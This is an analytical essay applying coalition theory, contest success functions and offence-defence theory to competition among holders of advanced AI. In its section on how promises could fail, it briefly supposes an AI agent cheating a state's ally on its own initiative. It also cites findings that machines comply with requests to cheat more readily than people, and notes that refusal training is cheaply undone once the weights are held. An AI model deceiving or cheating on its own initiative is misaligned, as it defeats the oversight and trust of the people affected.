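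But more powers also means more pairs that might fight. If the risk of war in each pair were proportional to the attention its members gave each other, the total risk would grow in proportion to the number of powers, and ten powers would fight five times as often as two. The argument holds only if the risk falls faster than attention does. Deutsch and Singer got this result by assuming a minimum share of attention below which a conflict can't escalate. Adding powers then makes the system safer once there are enough of them to push most pairs below that threshold.

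AI puts that assumption in doubt, because a government with thousands of AI analysts can watch every rival closely at once. Attention would no longer be as scarce as the argument requires. The same analysts might also reduce the guesswork that worried Waltz, though they can't find out what an ally will do in a crisis if the ally doesn't know yet.

The number of powers also doesn't show how equal they are. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, two powers with 55 and 45 percent are unstable because the larger one wins, while three with 40, 35 and 25 percent all survive. The Cold War superpowers were also unequal, but each had enough nuclear weapons to make defeating the other pointless, which the model doesn't account for.

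### Where AI makes balancing harder

Misjudged strength seems to be the reason for failure most likely to get worse. A government can count an opponent's warships and, with more difficulty, estimate the chips in its data centres. It can't easily see how good the opponent's training methods are or what its unreleased models can do. A leader with 40 percent of the world's computing power would be stronger than a coalition with the other 60 percent if its methods made each of its chips worth more than one and a half of the coalition's. The coalition might discover this only by fighting. A coalition might also form against a company that it wrongly believes has a secret lead.

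Timing is nearly as serious a problem. France, Russia and Britain took from 1894 to 1907 to reach the agreements that aligned them before the First World War. The lead in AI can change hands much faster. Google topped Artificial Analysis' index at the end of October 2026 but had lost the lead by the middle of November, so a coalition organised against it would soon have been opposing the wrong company. Leads that short end without a coalition. The dangerous lead is one that looks like the others for its first few months but keeps growing, so that by the time rivals are sure of it, they can no longer match it.

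AI also makes it easier for a leader to buy off potential opponents. A conqueror who offered an ally a province had to give it up, whereas an AI developer can give a friendly government access to its best model for little more than the cost of running it, and can later withdraw that access. The government gets something valuable but becomes more dependent on the leader. This is bandwagoning for profit on terms that favour the leader, and a coalition of weaker developers would struggle to make a better offer.

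Free riding may also get worse if the strongest actor can attack or control others through computer networks. In the old continental systems, a conqueror's neighbours knew they were next and had to act first. A leader working through networks would have no such neighbours, so every holder of capable AI could hope that another would be targeted first.

Even a coalition that forms in time may not be as strong as the sum of its members. Niou and Ordeshook's model adds up the resources of allies. That is roughly right for running AI, since a hundred data centres can run a hundred times as many copies as one. But training a new frontier model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data while they work, and clusters spread across several countries do this much less efficiently than a single large one. To catch up with the leader, the allies might have to put most of their chips in one place,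 and whoever controlled that place would have a large advantage over the rest of the coalition.

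## Coalitions that win and then exclude the rest

A coalition strong enough to stop a would-be dominant power is usually also strong enough to dominate everyone outside it. It may then exclude the outsiders, and later some of its own members. In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro combined against the Ottoman Empire and took most of its remaining European territory. In the summer of 1913 Bulgaria fought Serbia and Greece over how to divide that territory, and lost.

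### Fifty-one out of a hundred

Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If larger economies grow faster once AI does most of the work, 51 of these people could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 economically irrelevant. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. The group could keep shrinking this way to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 people. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody formed the first coalition.

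Whether that step is rational depends on what the members want. Suppose everyone starts with 1 percent of the economy and chance decides who survives each round. A member of the first 51 has a 2 in 51 chance of being one of the last two, who hold half each, so its expected share is about 2 percent. It also has a 96 percent chance of ending up with nothing. An actor that cares only about its expected share would join. One that puts survival first would stay out if that were safe, but it is safe only if at least 49 others also refuse, because otherwise 51 others could go ahead without it.

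Davidson gives four reasons why the fear of setting a precedent might not stop the first exclusion:

- The members may simply accept the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A shared ideology such as democracy may unite the bloc, and no smaller group inside it may have a similar cause to rally around.
- The members may use AI to bind themselves never to split again.
- The bloc may be a single country, whose government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

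Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing ways to hold a coalition together. Ideology may be weaker than this suggests, since Stalin's regime killed five of the seven members of the political bureau that the Bolsheviks formed in October 1917. A government is better placed to hold a bloc together, but whoever controls the government decides who benefits.

### Coalitions that last without promises

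Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, worked out where a series of exclusions stops when nobody can make a binding promise. Each actor has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the remaining actors' power can remove everyone else. The survivors divide all the resources in proportion to their power, so each actor would like to belong to a small winning group. But the survivors can then remove some of their own members by the same rule, so actors look ahead and refuse to join a group that would later remove them. A coalition lasts if it contains no smaller group that could both take over and last.

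If actors A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third. But if A and B removed C, B would have more than half of the remaining power and could then remove A, so A refuses. The weaker member of each other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three survive.

Suppose a fourth actor joins with a power of 10. The other three have a combined power of 12, more than half of the total of 22. They can remove the strongest actor and stop there, because they already know they are safe together. None of them would side with the strongest actor, because it could remove its partners afterwards. If its power were 13, it would have more than half of the total and could remove the other three by itself.

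A weak newcomer can also change who survives. If the fourth actor has a power of 2, the actors with 2, 3 and 4 together hold 9 of the total 14 and can remove the actor with 5, who was secure before the newcomer arrived. If any two of the three then removed the third, the weaker of the two would be exposed to the stronger.

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, all four actors in the example with 10 would survive, because each belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. Winners in their model take the loser's resources, and a threatened actor can protect itself by handing some over in advance. The 2008 model differs in that power can't change hands, so the strongest actor has nothing to offer. AI probably falls between the two, since a company can transfer chips or model weights to a potential enemy but would find it harder to transfer its researchers' experience.

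### Which sizes last

When the members are nearly equal, Acemoglu and colleagues found that only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on can last. Each number is twice the previous one plus one. Three members are safe because any pair that took over would break up. In a coalition of four, five or six, three members can exclude the rest and then last as a group. Seven members are safe because a takeover needs at least four, and no group of four, five or six would last.

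Davidson's example turns out differently if people look ahead and differ very slightly in power. A group of 51 wouldn't form, because 31 of its members could later remove the other 20. A group of 63 could form, exclude the remaining 37, and stop. Foresight limits the exclusions to one round, but those excluded still lose everything.

| Nearly equal actors at the start | Actors who survive |
|---|---|
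| 62 | 31 |
| 63 | 63 |
| 64 | 63 |
| 100 | 63 |
| 126 | 63 |
| 127 | 127 |

The result assumes that no two groups have exactly the same total power, and that the differences between actors are small enough for a larger group always to beat a smaller one. If all actors were exactly equal, the lasting sizes would instead be powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so 64 of 100 actors would survive. Two equal actors are safe together because neither has more than half the power, but if one is even slightly stronger, it can remove the other.

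The model is more useful for showing that an outsider's safety can depend on whether the insiders trust each other than for predicting that a real alliance will settle at 63 members. In the model, adding one actor to a starting group of 62 doubles the number of survivors, but no one can measure real power that precisely. The model also assumes that winners can remove losers without losing anything themselves.

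### Alliances and balancers

Niou and Ordeshook's *Alliances in Anarchic International Systems* (1994) examines which alliances can hold when no one can enforce them. It defines an alliance as a set of countries that follow collective security strategies towards each other but not towards outsiders. Some winning coalitions, including some minimal ones, can't form alliances. Alliances among smaller states can be stable, and a stable system doesn't have to divide into two blocs.

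According to the same article, only specific countries can act as balancer, a state outside the main blocs that can tip the result between them. Share of power alone rules out many candidates. Suppose two blocs hold 46 and 38 percent of all power, and two independent states hold 13 and 3 percent. The state with 13 percent can give either bloc a majority, but the state with 3 percent would bring even the larger bloc to only 49 percent.

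### What changes if members can bind themselves

If the actors with powers of 3 and 4 could make an unbreakable promise not to turn on each other, they would remove the actor with a power of 5. The weaker partner's share of the resources would rise from 25 to 43 percent and the stronger one's from 33 to 57 percent. Among the 100 near-equals, 51 could combine, exclude the other 49 and stop there, so binding promises would increase the number of losers from 37 to 49.

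If the weaker partner cares only about its average share and gets nothing when the promise fails, it gains by joining as long as the promise has more than a 7 in 12 chance of holding. An actor that puts survival first would want much better odds.

A modest advantage for defenders can have the same effect as a promise between partners not to remove each other. If removing someone took 58 percent of the power instead of just over half, the actors with 4 and 3 would still have just enough to remove the actor with 5, because together they hold 7 out of 12, or 58.3 percent. The actor with 4 couldn't then remove its partner, because 4 out of the remaining 7 is only 57.1 percent.

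Binding promises could also protect everyone, if all 100 promised never to exclude anybody. Theory doesn't determine which of these agreements people would reach. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models coalitions that sign binding agreements and then combine into larger ones. For one set of payoffs, it found only equilibria in which this process cycles, and couldn't establish whether there was another in which everyone ends up in one coalition.

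That model treats each coalition as a single rational player and permanently fixes the division of the gains when the members sign. According to the paper, letting members renegotiate would probably change the results materially. In an AI coalition, the pressure to renegotiate would be strong because the member that contributed most of the computing power at the start might contribute much less a few years later.

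### How AI could make promises binding

States have always struggled to bind their successors, and a treaty can't physically stop a later government from breaking it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI might change this. Two countries could build a treaty's terms into their automated armed forces, in a way that each could verify. Alternatively, a system that neither country controls, which the paper calls a treaty bot, could enforce the agreement. Such commitments might last indefinitely.

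*Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that obey their government except where an instruction would breach a particular treaty. If a country's army, ministries and intelligence services ran on such agents, the agents at every level would refuse an order to attack or cheat an ally. The article also expresses the hope that these agents could make it nearly impossible to revoke promises to share the future benefits of AI. That would help with a weaker partner's main worry, that the leader will stop sharing once it no longer needs help.

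Hardware offers another way to enforce an agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a mechanism in AI chips that would act as a trusted third party. A state could use it to prove that it was keeping to the rules without revealing everything it was doing, and the mechanism could optionally block computations that broke them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a separate processor on each device that would produce checkable claims about what the chip had done and would do.

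Two partners who distrusted each other could each supply one of these processors. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The partners would still need to enclose the part that compares the outputs in a casing they both trusted, perhaps made of several layers built by different sides. Aarne and Petrie add that countries outside the two blocs could also rely on such a device, provided the blocs didn't collude, but that collusion is exactly what a country worried about an exclusive coalition fears.

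### How the promises could fail

An attacker could tamper with the chips, build others in secret, or stockpile ones that lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and a thief might need only one such device to steal a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie also suggest several other protections, including factory inspectors and a chip registry. These measures would make large-scale cheating difficult, but a single theft could still let a member take a coalition's best model and leave.

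Promises that depend on how a model behaves are less secure. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A weak member of a coalition would need much the same assurance from a strong one. Developers can't yet make models reliably refuse harmful orders, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. The weak member would therefore have to know that its partner had not altered the model since the last inspection and was not hiding another powerful one. Even then, a well-behaved model might help to build a successor that would accept orders the first would refuse, or invent a weapon that works without any AI.

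Penalties for breaking a promise also deter less as the stakes grow. Patell and Guest consider an escrow arrangement, in which a state deposits assets that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. If a country deposits 3 percent of its yearly output and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only 0.3 percent of yearly output, while the gain from betraying its partners may have grown enormously. A state's intentions can also change, because a new government takes over or simply because domination has become possible.

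Automatic enforcement doesn't remove the need for trust either. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines agreements that carry out their own penalties through a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), and argues that someone still has to report violations. If a member of an AI coalition secretly trained a forbidden model, the ledger wouldn't record it until a trusted party supplied the evidence.

Before any of this works, AI agents could make alliances less trustworthy. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that an agent loyal only to its government has no career to lose and is less likely to leak evidence of a violation. If such an agent cheated an ally on its own initiative, the ally might reasonably assume it was following orders. Studies that the article cites found that machines complied with people's requests to cheat much more often than other people did.

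*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments dual-use, because it can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. A member of a coalition could irrevocably commit to shutting down a shared data centre unless it received a larger share. A whole bloc could commit to cutting off anyone who sold chips to outsiders.

These objections make permanent coalitions look very difficult with present technology. Temporary ones are much less demanding. Allies often have better access to each other's officials and facilities than rivals do, so they can use partial checks that rivals would reject. If their promise to each other holds for ten years, outsiders may fall too far behind to recover, and could remain excluded after the coalition ends.

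### Chip controls and a coalition of democracies

Export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them are the closest existing thing to an exclusive AI bloc. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, which produce some of the most important machines, introduced restrictions in 2023. Davidson thinks the chip controls may be the start of an attempt by the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, but Davidson thinks they would have to work hard to stop their technology from spreading.

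Washington's policy on who can buy American AI chips has shifted repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave 18 allies and partners nearly free access to the chips and capped sales to most other countries, including the NATO members Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In December 2025 the United States relaxed one of its main restrictions when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25 percent of the revenue. That same month the United States and partners including Japan and South Korea moved towards closer coordination by signing the Pax Silica declaration on securing the AI supply chain. Each government can still change its own export rules without the others' consent.

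In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more ambitious proposal. He called for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would seek military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Because it would keep admitting members, it would be less exclusive than the coalitions in the 2008 model, where each extra member reduces the others' shares. AI could partly avoid that problem, since one country can use a model without leaving less for others. But military control is harder to share, and countries that joined late would depend on the founders to keep their promises.

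The founders would also be very unequal. Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025. If that were the right measure of strength, the United States would need no allies and could drop any of them. Its allies have more influence than their share suggests because no country can make advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds machines that American firms can't currently replace. Davidson thinks a leader might still end such a dependence, either gradually or by accepting a large, temporary fall in output. An ally's place in the bloc would then be secure only until the leader could make what that ally supplies.

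## How much a lead in strength decides a conflict

In most of the coalition models above, an actor with 51 percent of the power always beats one with 49 percent and can take everything it has. Real conflicts are rarely this decisive. The stronger side may win only slightly more often than the weaker one, or win most but not all of what they are fighting over. Economists describe how strength affects results with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's investment in a conflict into its expected success.

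### The ratio form

The most common version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied competition for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers battles, lawsuits, elections, strikes and even sibling rivalry. If each of n actors puts some effort F into fighting, the success of actor i is:

pᵢ = Fᵢ^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m + … + Fₙ^m)

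Success can mean either the chance of winning the whole prize or the share of the prize that the actor gets. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict, or how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in what is won. Two equal efforts always give 50 percent each. The value of m matters when the efforts differ, as when one side puts in 60 units and the other 40:

| m | Ratio of success | Stronger side's success |
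|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 | 98% |

As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win. Lanchester's equations, a standard military model from the First World War, are an example of this extreme case, as is the coalition models' rule that any majority beats any minority.

When m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort adds less to a side's chance of success than the one before. When m is above 1, these gains rise at first and later diminish. At m = 2, they keep rising until a side's effort reaches about 58 percent of its opponent's, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success. A weak actor then does better to arm seriously or save its money than to build a small force.

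Decisiveness is different from the offence-defence balance, which concerns how much an attacker must invest relative to a defender. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* multiply one side's term in the formula by a separate factor for fighting skill or some other advantage. If that factor is 2 and both sides make equal efforts, the favoured side has a two-thirds chance of winning, whatever the value of m.

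### When a lead shrinks and when it grows

Suppose two actors hold 60 and 40 percent of all resources. In each round, both spend the same fraction of their holdings on fighting, then divide all the resources again according to the formula. Each round raises the ratio of their resources to the power m.

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 (60%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.5 (60%) |
| Round 1 | 1.22 (55%) | 1.5 (60%) | 2.25 (69%) |
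| Round 2 | 1.11 (53%) | 1.5 (60%) | 5.06 (84%) |
| Round 3 | 1.05 (51%) | 1.5 (60%) | 25.6 (96%) |

When m is below 1, the lead fades and the two sides end up almost equal. The stronger side ends up with nearly everything if m is above 1, though this can take many rounds. At m = 1.1, it has 74 percent after ten rounds and 94 percent after twenty.

The example puts everything at stake in every round. If the actors fought over only a tenth of their resources each time, the changes would be much slower. The example also assumes the weaker side spends no larger a share of its resources on fighting than the stronger side does. If the weaker side spends 30 percent and the stronger side 20 percent, both put in 12 units and they are level after one round, whatever the value of m.

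Weaker actors often have reason to fight harder, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. The lecture notes give a simple case with m = 1, in which two countries compete for a prize that neither yet owns. If the prize is worth 100 units to each of them, both do best by spending 25 on the contest, however much more they have. A country with 30 units therefore has the same chance of winning as one with 1,000. If the poorer country has only 9 units, it spends them all, the richer one spends 21, and the poorer one still has a 30 percent chance of winning.

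The rich country stops at 25 because further spending would cost more than the added chance of winning is worth. This assumes the prize has a modest, fixed value. A country fighting for its survival, or for permanent control of the world, would have much less reason to stop.

### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

In 1995 Hirshleifer used the contest success function to ask how long anarchy can last. His examples of anarchy included international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each actor divides its resources between production, which gives it an income, and fighting, which lets it keep or enlarge its resources. His two conditions for anarchy to last are strongly diminishing returns to fighting and enough income to survive. Both depend on the decisiveness parameter, m.

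In a simple version, n equal actors share a fixed total of resources, and each unit not spent on fighting produces one unit of income. Let f be the fraction of its resources that an actor spends on fighting. Once the division of resources settles, each actor's holdings are proportional to f to the power m/(1 − m). The division settles only when m is below 1, since otherwise gaps between the actors keep growing.

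At m = 0.5 that exponent is 1, so an actor that devotes a 10 percent larger fraction to fighting than its rival ends up with 10 percent more resources. At m = 0.9 the exponent is 9, and the same extra effort leaves it with 2.4 times as much as its rival. Everyone therefore fights harder as m rises. Each actor gains from more fighting until the extra resources no longer make up for the lost production, which happens at:

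f = m(n − 1) / (n − m)

With total resources of 100, this gives:

| m | Two actors: spent on fighting | Income of each | Five actors: spent on fighting | Income of each | Most actors that can survive if each needs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 43 | 21% | 16 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 | 44% | 11 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20 | 71% | 6 | 3 |

Ten actors could survive if none of them fought. As m approaches 1, fighting takes up almost all their resources, so their incomes fall below the minimum needed to survive before m reaches 1.

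Adding contenders reduces everyone's income in two ways. More actors split the same resources, and each spends a larger fraction of its share on fighting because that share is smaller relative to what it could win from the others.

Newcomers sometimes bring resources of their own. In a related model, Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, assumes that every new actor does so and that all actors fight over the combined output. More actors still mean more fighting. At m = 1, two actors spend half their resources on fighting, five spend 80 percent and ten spend 90 percent. A company that builds a new data centre is like Hausken's newcomer, while one that outbids others for a limited supply of chips is closer to the newcomer in the simple version above.

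These results can be reconciled with Deutsch and Singer's expectation that more powers would mean fewer wars. Deutsch and Singer were counting wars, whereas fighting effort in these models includes weapons that nobody ever uses. Ten heavily armed powers could be at peace and still be much poorer than two would be.

The models also represent each actor as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, replaced the actors with groups whose members each prefer to let others do the fighting. Anarchy then survived at values of m above 1 where Hirshleifer's version breaks down, although high decisiveness still made it less stable and reduced the number of groups it could support. Free riding hurts a group's chances of winning, but it limits how much all the groups fight. Automated armed forces could remove this restraint, since a government wouldn't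 have to persuade AI systems to take risks for it.

### Anarchy in the laboratory

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) tested a related model on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of 30 rounds, ten players chose whether to produce or to steal, and the producers chose how much of their time to spend on defence. More defence protected output but left less time to produce it. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Type A" instead of words like "predator". Duffy and Kim set the effectiveness of theft high enough that the predicted outcome was seven thieves and three producers, with the producers spending 70 percent of their time on defence.

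The results of three sessions came fairly close. Over the last ten rounds, these sessions averaged slightly more than seven thieves, and producers spent 56 percent of their time on defence. One session went much worse. Its producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defence in those rounds, and twice all ten players chose to steal, so there was nothing to take and nobody earned anything.

In three further sessions, an eleventh player acted as a government, setting the level of defence for all producers and earning the same as a producer. Theory predicted that this player would choose 80 percent and that theft would stop. Over the last ten rounds, the level averaged 79 percent, and an average of 0.57 of the other ten players were thieves. The governing players sometimes lowered the level to 70 percent, hoping that everyone would keep producing, but between four and eight players promptly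 turned to theft. Average earnings were $34.95, compared with $28.60 in the sessions without a government.

In Duffy and Kim's experiment, the players without a government often spent too little on defence, which suggests that real anarchy may be less stable than the equations imply. The improvement under a government is weaker evidence for handing control to a ruler, because the ruler in the experiment couldn't do better than an ordinary producer, whereas real rulers can.

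The experiment also kept the effectiveness of theft constant and gave everyone a fresh supply of time each round, so it couldn't show whether an early lead would grow. Two other experiments that Duffy and Kim describe varied the technology of conflict. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) had pairs of players divide their resources between production and taking from each other. When the technology favoured taking, players produced less. Under some technologies the gap between rich and poor players also narrowed, as the paradox of power predicts. Carter and Anderton (2001) found that the amount of predation changed when predation became more effective relative to defence. People evidently respond to the technology of conflict, but experiments on pairs of students playing for small sums can't show what value of m applies between states.

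### If the difference in strength matters

In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends anything at all. Lasting disarmament is therefore impossible, because when neither side is armed, the first to buy a single gun goes from a 50 percent chance to certain victory. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts:

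p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(F₁ − F₂)))

Here k sets how much a lead in strength matters, as m does in the ratio form. If k is 0.04, a side with 20 units has a 69 percent chance of winning against an opponent with none, and so does a side with 120 units against one with 100. In the ratio form with m = 1, those chances would be 100 and 55 percent.

Hirshleifer thought the difference form fitted military experience better, because a little extra strength is most valuable when the two sides are nearly equal. Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between German and Allied forces in the Second World War found roughly this pattern. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit a uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts where the loser has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

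The difference form allows both sides to remain unarmed. With k at 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, the first unit of effort adds about one percentage point to a side's chances, a gain worth no more than the unit itself. If one side instead values the prize at 400, it spends about 66 units, while the other spends nothing and keeps a 6.7 percent chance of winning.

Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, worked out the remaining cases and found four possible outcomes:

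- Peace: neither side arms.
- Submission: only the stronger side arms.
- Insurgency: the stronger side keeps a steady force, while the weaker one sometimes does nothing and sometimes attacks with an even larger force.
- War: both sides vary their efforts unpredictably.

A change in technology can move a conflict from one of these outcomes to another. If weapons become cheaper or more effective for both sides, peace can turn into war even though the balance between them hasn't changed. An advance that only one side has can turn peace into submission, and a large enough one can also turn war into submission. If weapons become cheaper for a side that has submitted, an insurgency can start. Greater uncertainty about who would win can restore peace, because extra effort then adds less to a side's chance of winning. Ewerhart concludes that better weapons are an important cause of conflict and less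 often a cure for it.

An advance in AI that strengthens every actor could be more dangerous than it looks. If only one actor makes a breakthrough, the others might surrender without a battle, which would keep down the number of wars but leave power concentrated.

The number of serious contenders can also fall without anyone being defeated. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) examined contests with several contenders in which chance plays little part. At least two contenders sometimes spend nearly as much as the prize is worth to the contender who values it second most. All the others stay out completely, even if they are equally strong and value the prize as much. An AI contest that depended little on chance could therefore have many holders of capable AI but only two competing for dominance.

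In the difference form, multiplying both sides' strength by the same factor raises the stronger side's chance of winning, while in the ratio form it leaves the chances unchanged. With k at 0.04, a side with 60 units against 40 has a 69 percent chance, but if both grow tenfold, to 600 and 400, the chance rises to 99.97 percent. Some economists have modified the formula because of this sensitivity to scale. If the sensitivity is even partly realistic, though, AI that multiplied everyone's strength equally would make existing leads more decisive.

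### What would make AI conflict more or less decisive

No one has measured m for conflict between holders of advanced AI. Estimating it would require a record of many conflicts in which both the efforts and the results were known, and no such record exists. Its value greatly affects the expected result. If computing power were the only source of strength, and the United States and China devoted the same fraction of it to a conflict, the fivefold American lead in Segal's figures would give the United States an expected success of 69 percent at m = 0.5 and 96 percent at m = 2.

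The ability to disable all of an opponent's systems at once would raise m. Many holders run the same models on the same kinds of chips, with much of the same software, so one undiscovered flaw could expose all of them. A side that was slightly better at finding such flaws might shut down its opponent before the opponent could respond. In a slower conflict, the opponent could repair the damage and learn from the first attacks.

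Capturing computing power would make the winner of one conflict stronger in the next. A conqueror who takes a city has to feed and police it, but a captured data centre could soon run the winner's models. The chips would have to survive the fighting, and the winner would need electricity, engineers and a way past any locks built into the hardware. An owner about to lose a data centre could also destroy it.

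Dispersed hardware would lower m, because an attacker would have to find and disable many separate sites. Backups would also lower it, because no network attack can reach a copy of a model's weights on a disconnected drive, and the owner can start again with whatever chips are left. Distance also protects hardware from capture, since a country that can break into a foreign data centre's network may be unable to send soldiers there.

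Some of this protection could weaken as AI improves. Hirshleifer's case for a softer defeat relied partly on the winner getting tired and distracted and not knowing where everything was. AI agents don't tire, and a victor with enough of them could keep searching for hidden machines indefinitely.

How decisive a lead is also depends partly on the weaker side's choices. That side can make a lead less decisive by spreading its chips over many sites and keeping spare equipment, though this is less efficient. A country that rents all its computing power from one foreign company is more vulnerable, because the company could cut off its access by closing an account. Spreading chips out protects the use of models better than training, because the few chips needed to run an open model are fairly easy to hide, unlike a cluster large enough to train a new frontier model. A stronger side might therefore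 be able to stop its rivals from building better models while they went on using the ones they already had.

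## Attack and defence when both sides gain more AI

Offence-defence theory studies how the resources needed to attack, relative to those needed to defend, affect war and peace. This ratio is called the offence-defence balance. An aggressor can do little with a lead in strength if attacking takes far more resources than defending, but when attacking takes few resources, even an actor that wants only to be left alone has reason to fear the others. AI will probably strengthen both attackers and defenders, but perhaps not equally, so the balance could shift.

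### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its modern form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If a country doubles its army because it fears invasion, it could also use that army to invade its neighbours, so they arm in response, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer.

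Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. With AI it is often impossible to tell them apart. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people fixing the software and to people breaking into it.

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) gives ten reasons to expect more war when conquest is easy. Aggression succeeds more often, which tempts even moderate states. States seize buffer zones and strong points because they can't defend the borders they have. They keep more secrets, break more agreements and build up weapons faster. States also gain more by striking first. Suppose a surprise attack turns a 1 to 2 disadvantage in forces into a 2 to 1 advantage. If attackers need three times the defender's forces to conquer, this changes little, but if they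 need only one and a half times, it can decide the war.

If the theory is right, wars should be more common in periods when conquest is easy or leaders think it is. States with exposed borders or tempting opportunities should start and fight more wars than others, and each state should fight more when its own opportunities are better. Van Evera found that in Europe since 1789, the frequency of war was loosely correlated with how easy conquest was and closely correlated with how easy leaders thought it was. Leaders were most mistaken from 1890 to 1918, when they thought conquest was easy although it was very hard. But Van Evera scored each period himself, and his scores include diplomatic conditions, such as whether Britain was willing to oppose a conqueror.

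Beliefs could matter just as much with AI, because governments can't inspect their rivals' unreleased models. A government that wrongly thinks a rival could disable its forces has the same reasons to arm or strike as one that is right.

### A ratio that changes with spending

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Jervis had counted the advantage of moving first as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann treated it separately.

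*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed why the ratio may change within an era as both sides spend more. If a state needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, it may need more or less than $6 million to overcome $2 million. A wall along half of a border achieves little, because attackers go around it, so doubling the spending to cover the whole border makes the wall much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

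Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a general contest success function, F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's. Success can be a matter of degree, such as the amount of territory taken or the number of computers disabled. They then measure the balance in two ways:

- Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a chosen level of success.
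- Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does when the two investments are in a fixed proportion, for instance equal.

On both measures, a higher number means that attack is easier. The first measure is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the two numbers change as both sides invest more.

### First attack gains, then defence

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can try to break through at several points along a border. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only so many troops can fit at each one. Suppose there are ten points with room for one attacking unit at each, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker puts 1 unit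 at each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at each point, so the 1 unit the attacker can fit there isn't enough to break through.

The software model works in much the same way. Both sides search a program for flaws. The defender fixes what it finds, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is:

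E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in the program, and each side finds one flaw on average per unit of effort until there are none left. The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. If there are ten flaws and each side spends 2 units of effort, the attacker finds two flaws, each with an 80 percent chance of being usable, so the expected number of usable flaws is 1.6.

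| Effort of each side | Invading units that break through | Usable software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

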